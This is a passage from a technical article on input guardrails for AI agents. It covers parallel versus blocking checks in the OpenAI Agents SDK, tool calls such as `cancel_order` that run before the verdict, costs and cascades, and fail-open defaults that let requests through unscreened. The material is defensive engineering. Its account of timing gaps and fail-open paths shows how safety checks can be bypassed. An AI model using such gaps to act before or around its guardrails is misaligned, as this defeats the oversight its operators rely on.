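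A maintainer of the SDK had earlier called parallel running the intended behaviour. That is a reasonable explanation for a tool call at 0.6 seconds, before the verdict exists, but much less convincing for one at 0.9 seconds, when the runner already has the verdict and could have acted on it. The library can prevent the later call by adding the missing cancellation, without making the agent wait. To prevent the earlier call, the agent has to wait for the verdict.

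Contributors then proposed two changes to the code as pull requests, which the maintainers can accept or decline. Pull request 1914 would have made every guardrail blocking. Pull request 1986, in October 2025, instead added the `run_in_parallel` setting and kept parallel as the default, so existing applications kept working as before.

An automated code reviewer found a serious mistake in an early version of pull request 1986. When the application streamed the agent's reply, displaying words as the model produced them, the agent still ran its first turn after a blocking guardrail (`run_in_parallel=False`) had tripped. A turn includes one model call and any tool calls the model makes, so a shop using this setting could have lost an order because of a request its guardrail had already rejected.

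Developers should test the setting rather than trust its name. They can give the agent a fake `cancel_order` that only counts how many times it is called, make the guardrail trip every time, and run a cancellation request with and without streaming. The count should be zero in both cases.

Fixes for late tool calls came after the new setting. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, a copy of the release notes from around February 2026, lists a fix that cancels the model task when a parallel input guardrail trips. This implies that the main agent's model call could previously continue after the tripwire. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, from around April 2026, lists a fix that stops streamed tool execution after a "known" tripwire. Both fixes take effect only once the runner has detected the tripwire, so neither helps with the call at 0.6 seconds.

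Each fix is one line in a list. The 0.8.0 entry in OpenAI's changelog, which lists breaking changes, describes the worker threads but not the guardrail fix. A team that stays on an old version because nothing in the changelog concerns it may therefore be running an agent that ignores its own tripwire for a while.

### The case for each default

OpenAI advises developers to use blocking execution when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel execution when speed matters more than avoiding work that the program may have to throw away. Few people would dispute this advice, but it is harder to decide what should happen when a developer never reads it.

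The argument for running the guardrail in parallel with the agent is that nearly all messages are innocent. If 1% of a shop's messages are forbidden, blocking delays 99 customers for every forbidden request it keeps the agent from starting on. If the agent only answers questions, a late verdict wastes some tokens but does no other harm. Making every guardrail blocking, as pull request 1914 proposed, would also have slowed existing applications that had no tools worth protecting.

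The argument for blocking is that developers can easily notice when they don't need it. Unnecessary blocking slows the chat window, which leads the developer to look for the reason, whereas a developer who needed blocking but used parallel execution sees nothing wrong until a customer asks where an order went. Parallel execution also loses part of the saving from a cheap check, because the expensive model is already running when the verdict arrives.

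DEENUU1 (2026) proposed the opposite default for Pydantic AI, another library for building agents. The proposed `InputGuard` blocks unless the developer sets `parallel=True`. It runs before every model request, whereas the Agents SDK checks only the initial input, so an agent that needs five model calls would wait for the guard five times. In parallel mode, the guard runs alongside the model call and cancels it if the guard trips. The proposal describes this as saving tokens when the guard is slower than the model. That appears to be a mistake, because a slower guard returns after the model has finished and the tokens have been used.

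Blocking seems the better default for an agent whose tools can change something. A developer can easily turn it off after measuring the delay, but one who starts with parallel execution won't know to change it until they discover that a tool can run before the verdict arrives. The SDK's default is parallel execution, which suits a chatbot better than an agent with `cancel_order`.

### How many side effects come before the verdict?

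Suppose the shop gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are forbidden, and its guardrail catches 90% of those. Suppose also that in 20% of runs the agent makes a tool call with a side effect before the verdict arrives. If the 20% applies equally to the requests the guardrail catches, then

```
forbidden requests:             1,000,000 x 0.01 = 10,000
caught by the guardrail:           10,000 x 0.90 =  9,000
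caught after a side effect:         9,000 x 0.20 =  1,800
```

A report on the guardrail would show 9,000 blocked requests in either mode, which is 90% of the forbidden requests and matches the rate the shop found in testing. Blocking execution prevents any side effect in all 9,000, but parallel execution does so in only 7,200, so the guardrail protects the shop's orders from just 72% of the forbidden requests.

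The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two things are independent, and they probably aren't. A student who pastes in an algebra problem gives the agent no reason to call `cancel_order`, so for pure homework requests the number could be close to zero. Somebody who writes to the shop to get orders cancelled is asking for that tool call, and the agent may make it right away. If 60% of the caught requests were like this, 5,400 would have had a side effect. The shop should therefore measure the share among the requests its guardrail catches, by comparing the time of each tool call with the time of the verdict. An average over all traffic could be far too high or far too low.

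The agent may also act before a false alarm arrives. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of the 990,000 permitted requests, the shop turns away 9,900 customers. If the agent acts before the verdict in 20% of those cases, it has already done something for 1,980 of them. Some will see the refusal and ask again. Trying to cancel an order twice does little harm, but trying to place one twice could result in two parcels.

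### Letting the agent think while its tools wait

The shop can start the agent immediately and make only its tool calls wait for the verdict, because the model can't cancel anything without a tool call. For "Cancel order 123", the model would call `cancel_order` at 0.6 seconds, the software would hold the call until the verdict arrives at 0.8 seconds, and the cancellation would then go ahead. With full blocking, it would happen at 1.4 seconds.

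One way to build this is to put the wait inside the tool:

```python
@function_tool
async def cancel_order(ctx: RunContextWrapper, order_id: int) -> str:
    verdict = await ctx.context.homework_check
    if verdict.is_math_homework:
        return "The order was not cancelled."
    return await shop.cancel(order_id)
```

Here the application starts the homework check as a task before it starts the agent, and stores the task in the run's context as `homework_check`. The tool waits for the task's result, but the `await` line takes almost no time if the result is already there. The guardrail function can wait for the same task and set the tripwire from its result, so both need only one call to the guardrail model. Whichever gets the verdict first blocks the order if the verdict is true. Because the wait is in the tool, it still works after a handoff to another agent.

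The approval mechanism in the Agents SDK can do the same job, but it is more complex. When a tool requires approval, the runner records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a saved state from which the application can resume the run. OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" can make the decision, so the shop's code could approve the call as soon as the homework check passes. If a person decides, the check will finish before the call runs anyway, because a person needs more than 0.2 seconds to read and approve a cancellation.

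In OpenAI's TypeScript sample for `cancel_order`, the loop that handles interruptions prints the tool's name and then approves the call without asking anyone. This is fine as a demonstration, but developers who copy it get no protection until they add a step that decides whether to approve the call. The Python sample in NewReleases' copy of the 0.8.0 notes asks for approval and rejects the call if the answer is no.

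### Which tools can start early?

Holding every tool call until the verdict is a little stricter than necessary. A tool that only looks up an order changes nothing, so it could run immediately while `cancel_order` waits. The sample in the 0.8.0 notes shows that approval can be required for individual tools. Its agent can look up the weather freely but needs permission to look up the temperature.

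Early lookups help most when the agent needs several steps. The table continues the example, assuming 0.6 seconds for each of the main agent's model calls, 0.8 seconds for the verdict, and no time for the lookup. The middle columns show when `cancel_order` runs on a permitted request.

| Design | Agent cancels at once | Agent looks up the order first | State of things if the guardrail trips |
|---|---|---|---|
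| Parallel | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | The order may be gone |
| Blocking | 1.4 s | 2.0 s | The agent never started |
| Parallel, all tool calls held | 0.8 s | 1.4 s | The order is safe; the shop has paid for some model output |
| Parallel, only `cancel_order` held | 0.8 s | 1.2 s | The order is safe; a lookup may have run |

In the bottom row, an agent that looks up the order first is as fast as it would be with no protection, because the verdict arrives during the model's second call. This looks like the best arrangement for the shop, provided the shop sorts its tools correctly.

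The sorting takes some care because a tool that seems only to read data can have other effects. A tool named `get_quote` may reserve stock for ten minutes. A tool that fetches a web page changes nothing in the shop, but it sends an outside server an address that can contain anything the model put in it. A lookup can also bring a customer's personal details into a conversation that the guardrail is about to stop, which is harmless only if nothing from that conversation reaches the screen. It is sensible to hold any tool that nobody has examined until the verdict arrives.

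Hosted tools, such as web search, can't wait for the verdict. They run on the provider's servers, so the shop's code has no function where the `await` line could go, and tool guardrails don't cover them. If an agent's hosted tools could do damage, the agent needs full blocking, or those tools should be removed.

### Should the customer see the reply before the check finishes?

Most chat services stream their replies because people would rather watch text appear than look at a blank window. If a guardrail trips after text has appeared, the service can delete it, but the user may already have read it. A student with an algebra problem might see "x = 4" in the first line, and a guardrail that trips after that makes little difference to them.

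OpenAI's *Examples*, for the company's separate Guardrails library, lists a sample program for each choice. "Streaming (fast)" displays the output while the guardrails run, and "Blocking (slow)" finishes the checks before it displays anything.

With an input guardrail, the main agent can start writing immediately while the application buffers its output. When the verdict arrives, the application releases or discards the buffered text. If the agent's first words are ready at 0.6 seconds and a passing verdict comes at 0.8, the customer waits an extra 0.2 seconds and then sees a normal stream.

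An output guardrail is harder to accommodate because it judges the finished reply, and if the reply was streamed, the customer has already seen it by then. An application could check each paragraph before releasing it, but this adds a model call per paragraph. It would also cause some wrong verdicts that checking the whole text would avoid, since a paragraph of arithmetic from a reply about a refund can look like homework when judged alone. Holding the entire reply until the verdict arrives is simpler. The shop might do that only for replies where a bad sentence would be expensive, such as a promise of compensation, and stream everything else.

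Streaming also complicates stopping the agent. On the forum for LangGraph, a library that arranges agents as a graph of connected steps, gui asked in *Interrupt parallel branch execution* how to stop an agent the moment a guardrail running beside it fails, when the agent's words go straight to the user. The reply was to raise an ordinary exception in the guardrail step, because LangGraph then cancels every step still running beside it. That ends the stream, but the half-finished answer stays on the screen unless the application removes it. Code that catches the tripwire therefore has to deal with that text as well as print a refusal.

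### Several checks at the same time

A shop with more than one guardrail can also run them at the same time. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* gives an example where one model checks a message for unsafe content while another checks whether it is on topic ("rail" is NVIDIA's word for a check). The shop can run both checks together whether or not it makes the main agent wait for them.

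NVIDIA recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on each other and spend most of their time waiting for outside services. It advises running them in sequence when they mainly use the computer's own processor, since there is little waiting to overlap. It also suggests running them in sequence during development, because a fixed order makes problems easier to trace.

Its main warning is about checks that modify the input. Suppose one check removes card numbers from the customer's message and another sends the message to an outside model to ask whether it is homework. The outside model never receives the card number if the removal finishes first, but if the checks run in parallel, it may receive either the original or the cleaned message, depending on timing. NVIDIA calls this a race condition and warns that the results can differ from those of running the same checks in sequence.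 Likewise, a main agent that starts alongside the removal may pass the card number to a tool before the check removes it.

In the Agents SDK, a guardrail function's result has no field for a rewritten message, which makes this mistake less likely. A function could still change data in the shared context while another guardrail reads it. The safe order is to finish any step that rewrites the message before starting the checks that only read it. Those checks then read the same version that the main agent will receive, and they can run at the same time.

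## How much time and money does the check add?

A homework check can add nothing to the customer's wait, or it can take longer than the main agent takes to answer. The delay depends mostly on how much text the guardrail model writes and whether the main agent waits for the check to finish.

### Where the time goes in one call

The time for one call to the guardrail model has four parts:

```
guardrail time = network and queueing
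               + input tokens x reading time per token
               + output tokens x writing time per token
               + parsing
```

Network time hardly depends on the message, and parsing two fields takes well under a millisecond. Reading time grows slowly with the input because the model processes many input tokens at once. Writing is much slower per token because the model generates output tokens one at a time.

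The table uses round numbers chosen for illustration: 0.15 seconds for the network and queue, 10,000 tokens read per second, 100 tokens written per second, and prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens.

| Guardrail model reads | Guardrail model writes | Time | Cost per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | Verdict only (10 tokens) | 0.30 s | $108 |
| 500 tokens | Verdict and a one-sentence reason (40 tokens) | 0.60 s | $132 |
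| 5,000 tokens | Verdict and a one-sentence reason (40 tokens) | 1.05 s | $1,032 |
| 500 tokens | Long reasoning, then the verdict (510 tokens) | 5.30 s | $508 |

The one-sentence reason doubles the time the check takes and raises its cost by 22%. A long input adds less than half a second but makes the check almost eight times as expensive.

Long inputs are common because the Agents SDK gives the guardrail the same input as the main agent, which may be the whole conversation. In that case, when the customer sends a tenth message, the guardrail model processes the first nine again. The developer can send it only the latest message, but that removes context the guardrail may need. For example, "What about the next one?" doesn't show that the previous question was an algebra problem.

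A sample log in NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* shows the same imbalance between input and output. Four guardrail model calls used 29,465 input tokens and 380 output tokens, and according to the log they took 1.75 of the 1.81 seconds. The log is a single example rather than a benchmark, and it may come from a different setup, because its token count is far larger than the prompts printed on the same page would produce.

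### What the customer waits for

If the application holds the agent's reply until the verdict arrives, the customer's wait is

```
blocking delay = guardrail time + agent time
parallel delay = the larger of the two
```

When the guardrail takes 0.6 seconds and the agent takes 2.0, the customer waits 2.6 seconds with blocking execution and 2.0 with parallel execution. The check adds no delay in parallel, and still wouldn't if it took 1.9 seconds. With long reasoning, the guardrail takes 5.3 seconds, so the customer waits 5.3 seconds in parallel and 7.3 with blocking.

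For a streamed reply, the agent time in both formulas is only the time until the first words are ready, so even a parallel check is more likely to add a delay.

Parallel execution wastes some of the agent's work. Suppose the guardrail stops 2% of 1,000,000 requests:

```
stopped requests:                 1,000,000 x 0.02  =    20,000
agent time wasted on them:           20,000 x 0.6 s =    12,000 s
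agent time on the others:           980,000 x 2.0 s = 1,960,000 s
extra waiting with blocking:        980,000 x 0.6 s =   588,000 s
```

The waste is about 0.6% of the useful agent time. If stopping the agent saved nothing and the shop paid for every answer in full, the waste would still be only about 2%. Blocking avoids this waste but makes customers wait a combined 163 hours. Parallel execution is clearly better here on cost and speed alone. The main reason to use blocking is to prevent tools from running before the verdict.

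By the same arithmetic, even a cheap check may save little or no money. Suppose one run of the main agent costs 1 cent. Stopping 2% of requests before the agent starts saves $200 per million requests, while the check with a one-sentence reason costs $132. If the check runs in parallel, the agent has done about 30% of its work when the verdict arrives, so the saving falls to about $140 and the shop roughly breaks even. The check with long reasoning costs $508 and loses money whether it runs before the agent or in parallel.

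In general, a blocking guardrail saves money only if each check costs less than the cost of an agent run multiplied by the share of requests the guardrail stops. If it stops 2% of requests, the check has to cost less than a fiftieth of an agent run. A shop may still want a check that costs more than that, because the share of homework requests might rise above 2% once students hear that the chat window solves equations for free.

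### Why a few slow checks matter

Response times usually have a slow tail, where most calls finish near the typical time but a few take much longer. The provider may be busy, the network may have to resend something, or the model may write an unusually long reason. An average doesn't show this spread. A guardrail that takes 0.5 seconds in 95% of calls and 4 seconds in the other 5% averages 0.675 seconds, which doesn't describe either group well.

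The tail gets worse when several guardrails run together, because the application has to wait for the slowest. Suppose five guardrails each have a 5% chance of taking more than one second, independently of each other. All five finish in time only if none is slow:

```
chance that all five are on time:    0.95^5 = 0.774
chance that at least one is late:  1 - 0.774 = 0.226
```

So 22.6% of requests wait more than a second, even though each guardrail takes that long on only 5% of calls. To bring the share of delayed requests down to 5%, each guardrail would have to take more than a second on only about 1% of calls.

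Guardrails that use the same provider probably aren't independent, since a busy period slows them all. The share of late requests would then fall between 5% and 22.6%. Running the checks one after another doesn't avoid these delays and also adds up their normal times, so five checks of 0.6 seconds each take 3 seconds.

Running the guardrail in parallel with the main agent also hides some of the delay from slow checks. If the agent takes 2.0 seconds, a guardrail that takes 1.5 adds no delay. With a blocking guardrail, the customer waits for the whole of every slow check, unless the application sets a timeout and decides what to do without a verdict.

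### Measured delays

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They defined extra delay as the response time with the guardrail minus the time without it. They tested the guardrails on NVIDIA H800 graphics processors, with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the protected model, using ordinary instructions and harmless prompts that look harmful. Most guardrails added no more than about 0.5 seconds. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving its verdict, was among the slowest and used the most memory.

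They also found that the same guard model adds more delay when it checks outputs than when it checks inputs, because an output check has to wait for the finished answer. Some input checks had a negative delay because blocking a prompt saves the time the protected model would have spent answering it. The shop shouldn't expect this effect when it stops only 2% of requests.

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) timed many of the same guardrails with the same protected model on older RTX A6000 processors, and some took much longer. The protected model alone took 0.86 seconds, Llama Guard 0.71, WildGuard 4.77 and GuardReasoner 11.90. Part of the gap between Llama Guard and WildGuard may come from WildGuard's longer output, which covers the prompt, the reply and whether the reply was a refusal.

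The two papers probably disagree partly because they measured different things. SelfDefend, a guardrail that runs alongside the protected model, added negligible delay in the survey but took 1.73 or 5.35 seconds in *SelfGrader*, depending on its prompt. A parallel check can take seconds and still add no delay if the main model takes longer. Other differences are harder to explain. Prompt Guard, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, also added negligible delay in the survey, but *SelfGrader* lists 10.28 seconds for it. A model that small shouldn't take ten seconds on either processor, so something in the setup probably slowed it down.

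General models used as judges can be slower still. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six systems 200 short requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The systems answered four yes-or-no questions about possible harm and rated its severity. One system was Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for answers the developer has defined in advance.

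| System | Kind | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Trained guard model | 0.71 s | Zhang and colleagues, RTX A6000 |
| WildGuard | Trained guard model | 4.77 s | Zhang and colleagues, RTX A6000 |
| GuardReasoner | Guard model that reasons first | 11.90 s | Zhang and colleagues, RTX A6000 |
| Jev | Judge that writes no text | 0.7 s (median) | Li and colleagues, vendor's service |
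| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model as judge | 3.9 s (median) | Li and colleagues, through a relay |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model as judge | 4.6 s (median) | Li and colleagues, through a relay |
| GLM-5.2 | General model as judge | 8.7 s (median) | Li and colleagues, through a relay |
| GLM-5.3 | General model as judge | 11.1 s (median) | Li and colleagues, through a relay |
| GLM-5.1 | General model as judge | 23.9 s (median) | Li and colleagues, through a relay |

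The relay, a commercial service that forwards requests to several providers, adds an unknown amount of time. The judges are also large models answering several questions, whereas the homework guardrail would use a small model to answer one question. The table still gives a good reason not to use the main agent's own model for the check, because under blocking, a judge that takes 4.6 seconds would more than triple the wait for an agent that takes 2 seconds.

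Jev is cheap as well as fast. At the vendor's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, a million checks of 500 tokens each would cost $21. But Jev wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models. These requests were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary requests such as "Cancel order 123" should be far lower.

The table shows the median time but not how much longer the slower calls take. To find that out, a shop has to time its own guardrail, preferably at the busiest hour of the day.

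### Anthropic's overhead, from 23.7% to about 1%

Companies that run their own models usually measure a check's compute as a share of the main model's. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't.

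*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier, both built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, that guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added an estimated 23.7% to the compute. The estimate applies a cost per token to a random sample of real queries and assumes efficient caching. It was the lowest of the options compared, which included prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself to act as the judge.

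Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, which judged better but needed 50% more compute. A two-stage design with newer models then cut compute to 27.8% of what the old pair used, and the final system needed 3.5%.

The final system gets most of its saving from a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers Claude already computes while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

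Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a total of roughly 1% extra compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That fits the other figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the two papers don't use exactly the same baseline. The same check would be a larger share of the bill when guarding a smaller, cheaper model.

A company that rents its model can't copy the probe, because the provider doesn't expose those internal numbers. Even a company that owns its model may pay more for a different kind of check. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for signs of misalignment, which OpenAI says takes significant compute.

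### A shorter verdict, a smaller model or a cache

The easiest way to save time is to cut the written reason from the verdict. The developer then loses an explanation that helps with debugging, and perhaps some accuracy on borderline messages. NVIDIA's current example limits each verdict to 50 tokens, which is enough for a short JSON answer but not a long explanation.

*SelfGrader* asks a model for a grade from 0 to 100 and reads the probabilities of the possible numbers at the first position of the answer, without waiting for generated text. This took 0.77 seconds, even though the method uses two prompts, one about how malicious the message is and one about how benign it is. Dropping the second prompt would save work, but it raised false alarms on harmless test prompts from 1.9% to 29.3%, so a developer who trims a check needs to test it again.

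A smaller model reads and writes faster and costs less per token. Anthropic chose speed and lower cost when it moved its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Haiku. But *Constitutional Classifiers* compared five model sizes with the same training data and found that larger classifiers consistently caught more. Whether that matters depends on the policy. A small model can probably recognize a pasted equation, but it may struggle to classify a message from the parent who wants to cancel a homework planner.

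With prompt caching, the provider keeps its processed copy of text that starts many requests, so the model doesn't have to read it again. The repeated text has to be identical and come first, so the policy belongs before the customer's message. Caching cuts the reading time and the input bill, but not the writing time. The shop would save almost nothing on the homework policy, which is one sentence long. It could save a good deal on long conversations that grow one message at a time.

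The application can also store whole verdicts and reuse them when the same message comes again. This works for "Where is my order?" but is risky for "Yes, please", whose meaning depends on the question before it. The shop has to delete the stored verdicts whenever it changes the policy.

### A cascade, worked through

In a cascade, a cheap check runs on every input and sends only the doubtful cases to a stronger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to quickly reject the vast majority of candidates.

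If each cheap check costs c, each strong check costs C, and the cheap check passes on a share e of requests, the average cost is

```
cost per request = c + e x C
```

This formula matches Anthropic's figures well. In the two-stage design, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, as Cunningham and colleagues report. In the final system, the first stage is the nearly free probe, which sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction they report.

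Suppose the shop has a cheap check that costs $20 per million requests and takes 0.2 seconds, and a strong one that costs $400 per million and takes 1.5 seconds. The cheap check clears 90% of messages and sends the other 10% to the strong one.

```
cheap check on all 1,000,000 requests:    $20
strong check on 100,000 requests:         $40
total:                                    $60    (strong check on everything: $400)

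average delay:  0.2 + 0.10 x 1.5 = 0.35 s        (strong check on everything: 1.5 s)
```

The cascade cuts the cost by 85% and the average delay by more than three quarters. But customers with doubtful messages wait 1.7 seconds for the check, which is longer than if the shop used only the strong check. If the main agent runs in parallel and takes 2.0 seconds, the check adds no delay. With a blocking check, one customer in ten waits 3.7 seconds for a reply.

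The cascade also misses more, because the strong model never sees what the cheap one clears. Say 20,000 of the million requests are forbidden, the cheap check sends on 95% of those, and the strong check catches 90% of whatever forbidden requests it gets:

```
strong check alone:    20,000 x 0.90        = 18,000 caught
cascade:               20,000 x 0.95 x 0.90 = 17,100 caught
```

The shop saves $340 and lets in another 900 homework requests, which cost it $9 at 1 cent each. That trade is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be if each miss could make somebody lose an order.

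The developer can reduce these extra misses by making the cheap check flag more messages. This does less harm than with a single guardrail, because a wrongly flagged message gets a second check instead of a refusal. It also increases e, but in this example the cascade costs less than the strong check alone as long as the cheap check sends on fewer than 95% of all messages.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea inside a single monitor that reads a model's internal activations. The monitor starts with the parts of its calculation that need the least compute and runs the rest only if the answer is still uncertain. It often performs about as well as the full calculation. All such designs rely on the first stage giving uncertain results in the cases it would get wrong, which doesn't always happen.

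At 1,000 messages a day, the single check with a one-sentence reason costs about $48 a year, so a small shop may not save enough to justify testing and maintaining a second model.

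## What happens when the guardrail is down, slow or gives no usable verdict?

When the guardrail model gives no usable verdict, the customer is still waiting, so the application needs a rule for handling unchecked messages.

### What the program receives instead of a verdict

Several quite different faults leave the program without a verdict. The numbers in the table are the status codes that web services typically return.

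| Event | What the program receives | Does a second try help? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing, until its own time limit runs out | Often |
| Network failure or overloaded provider | A connection error, or error 503 | Often |
| Rate limit (the account has sent too many requests) | Error 429 | Only after a pause |
| Login error, such as an expired key | Error 401 or 403 | No |
| Retired or mistyped model name | Usually error 404 | No |
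| Refusal by the guardrail model | A successful response with no verdict in it | Rarely |
| Unreadable reply | A successful response that the parser rejects | Sometimes |

Refusals and unreadable replies are easy to overlook because the call itself succeeded. Whether they occur also depends on what the message says, whereas an outage affects homework requests and cancellations alike.

Developers partly decide when a check times out. An answer on Microsoft's support forum discusses replies that hang for as long as 600 seconds, and a program with no time limit could keep the customer waiting that long. With a limit, the program gives up earlier and treats the slow check as missing.

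Login errors and retired model names are different again, because every check fails until somebody changes the configuration.

### Failing open and failing closed

When the guardrail gives no usable verdict, an application fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it stops it. These terms don't cover cases where the guardrail returns a wrong verdict.

OpenAI's separate Guardrails library fails open by default, which its *Quickstart* calls "fail-safe" mode. In this mode, a check that can't run returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to switch to "fail-secure" mode, which raises an exception instead.

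These names probably come from electric door locks. A fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that people can get out, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. But on a railway, a fail-safe signal turns red. A developer thinking of the railway meaning will assume that "fail-safe" mode stops the request.

In the default mode, the tripwire has the same value when a check fails to run as when a message passes. OpenAI's TypeScript version records the failure in two other fields, `executionFailed` and `originalException`, but an application that reads only the tripwire can't tell an approved message from an unchecked one. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as its example of a failed check, which is worrying because a single typo could turn the guardrail off for every customer while the chat window keeps working.

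Mend's *Error handling* documents a similar library with the same switch and default. It lists possible causes including a missing software component and a bad configuration, neither of which goes away by itself.

### What other products do by default

Cloud providers' own filters often fail open. In Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The program receives an ordinary answer with status 200, which means success. An error called `content_filter_error` appears in the response's `content_filter_results` section. A blocked prompt produces status 400, so a program that checks only the status code can recognize a block but will mistake an unfiltered answer for a filtered one. Microsoft advises developers to check for `content_filter_error`.

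This fault can persist. In the forum post *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) reported getting the error every time, although the blocklist they were testing did block inputs.

Google's Model Armor is a service that screens prompts and replies. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error, but permission and quota problems still produce an error when it is set to block. That seems better than treating a mistyped model name like an outage, because somebody has to fix a permission, while an outage usually ends on its own. However, requests also continue unscreened in regions where Google doesn't offer Model Armor, and that can last indefinitely. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns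 that a normal reply with no block signal doesn't prove that the screening ran.

The default can also depend on how an application connects to the service. LiteLLM, software that forwards requests to many providers, has its own `fail_on_error` setting for Model Armor, which determines whether a request fails when the screening fails.

Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses Llama Guard 3 and lets a developer set each category of harmful content to "block" or "flag". If any category is set to "block" and Llama Guard doesn't respond, the gateway stops the request, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*. If categories are set only to "flag", the request proceeds without evaluation, according to a preview of Cloudflare's documentation from August 2026. This makes sense because a flagged message would have gone through anyway, so the developer loses only the flag during an outage.

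When a check can't run, the security company Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* refuses a tool call by default but lets a user's text through. With the support agent, a customer would still be able to chat during an outage but not cancel anything.

For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends checking each sensitive tool call against the agreed scope of the job, and failing closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. If an agent attacks the wrong company's server, a later verdict can't undo the harm.

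### PolicyGuard blocks on every error

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a guardrail that fails closed in every case. It checks what programmers type into coding agents for passwords, personal data and company secrets before the text reaches the agent's model. It blocks the prompt if the guardrail model takes longer than 10 seconds (a limit the developer can change), the provider returns an error, the reply isn't valid JSON, or the verdict is a word the program doesn't recognize.

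Kim and Shim argue for blocking when the guardrail fails, because a leaked password can't be taken back, while a wrongly blocked programmer is only inconvenienced. They work at OpenAI, whose Guardrails library has the opposite default, but that library also has to serve chatbots that have nothing to leak.

The test results suggest what failing closed could cost. The main guardrail model, a 20-billion-parameter system called gpt-oss-safeguard, returned valid JSON for 834 of 927 prompts. The design calls for blocking the other 93, but in the test a fallback parser extracted verdicts from them. PolicyGuard then wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts. If the bad replies were spread evenly and the program had blocked all of them, that share would have been

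```
0.03 + 0.97 x (93 / 927) = 0.127
```

or about 13%. A programmer who loses one harmless prompt in eight may start looking for a way to turn the guardrail off. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B returned valid JSON every time in the same test, so a team that wants to fail closed should choose a model that keeps to the format, or enforce the format with constrained decoding.

### What the Agents SDK does when a guardrail function raises an error

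In the TypeScript SDK, a guardrail function that throws an error ends the run with a `GuardrailExecutionError`, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. The tripwire's error has a different type, so the shop's code can show one message for an outage and another for a homework request.

The Python version passes the guardrail's original error to the code that started the run, but any other guardrail still working at that moment keeps running. *fix(run): cancel sibling guardrail tasks when one raises* (adityasingh2400, 2026) demonstrated this with one guardrail that failed immediately and another that took half a second. The slower guardrail finished after the error had reached the calling code. The proposed fix, still a draft in May 2026, cancels the slower guardrail.

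The leftover guardrail wastes a model call. Also, if the shop's code lets the message through after the error, it may admit one that the other guardrail was about to block.

When a guardrail function raises an error, the SDK fails closed, in that the customer gets no reply unless the shop writes code for that case. This protection is incomplete under parallel execution because the agent may have called `cancel_order` before the error arrived. With a ten-second timeout, the agent has ten seconds to do so. In the TypeScript homework guardrail, a missing answer leaves the tripwire false, so the same guardrail can fail closed in an outage and fail open on an empty answer.

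Arcjet warns Python developers not to raise an error from a tool guardrail, because the error either halts the run or is swallowed by the SDK's default handler for tool errors. Arcjet's own helper instead rejects the tool call with a message.

### How many requests does each choice affect?

Suppose the main agent is available for 99.9% of requests and the guardrail for 99.5%, and their failures are independent. Out of 1,000,000 requests:

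```
agent available:                       1,000,000 x 0.999 = 999,000
agent and guardrail both available:      999,000 x 0.995 = 994,005
agent available, guardrail not:          999,000 x 0.005 =   4,995
```

If the shop fails closed, it serves 99.40% of requests, counting correct refusals as served. If it fails open, it serves 99.90%, but about 5,000 requests go through unchecked.

If 1% of messages are forbidden, the unchecked ones include about 50 forbidden messages. A guardrail that catches 90% would have stopped 45 of them. It also misses about 1,000 forbidden messages in normal operation, so failing open adds less than 5% to that number. A shop that fails closed avoids those 45 extra misses but turns away more than 4,900 customers who did nothing wrong.

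For a homework guardrail, 45 misses at 1 cent each cost 45 cents, which is far too little to justify failing closed. Failing closed is the better choice if each miss loses somebody an order, or if the agent can move money.

Every additional guardrail that fails closed lowers availability further. With five of them, each available 99.5% of the time and failing independently, the shop serves

```
0.999 x 0.995^5 = 0.974
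```

or 97.4% of requests. More than 25,000 customers in a million then get no answer, although each part works almost all the time.

### When the agent and the guardrail fail together

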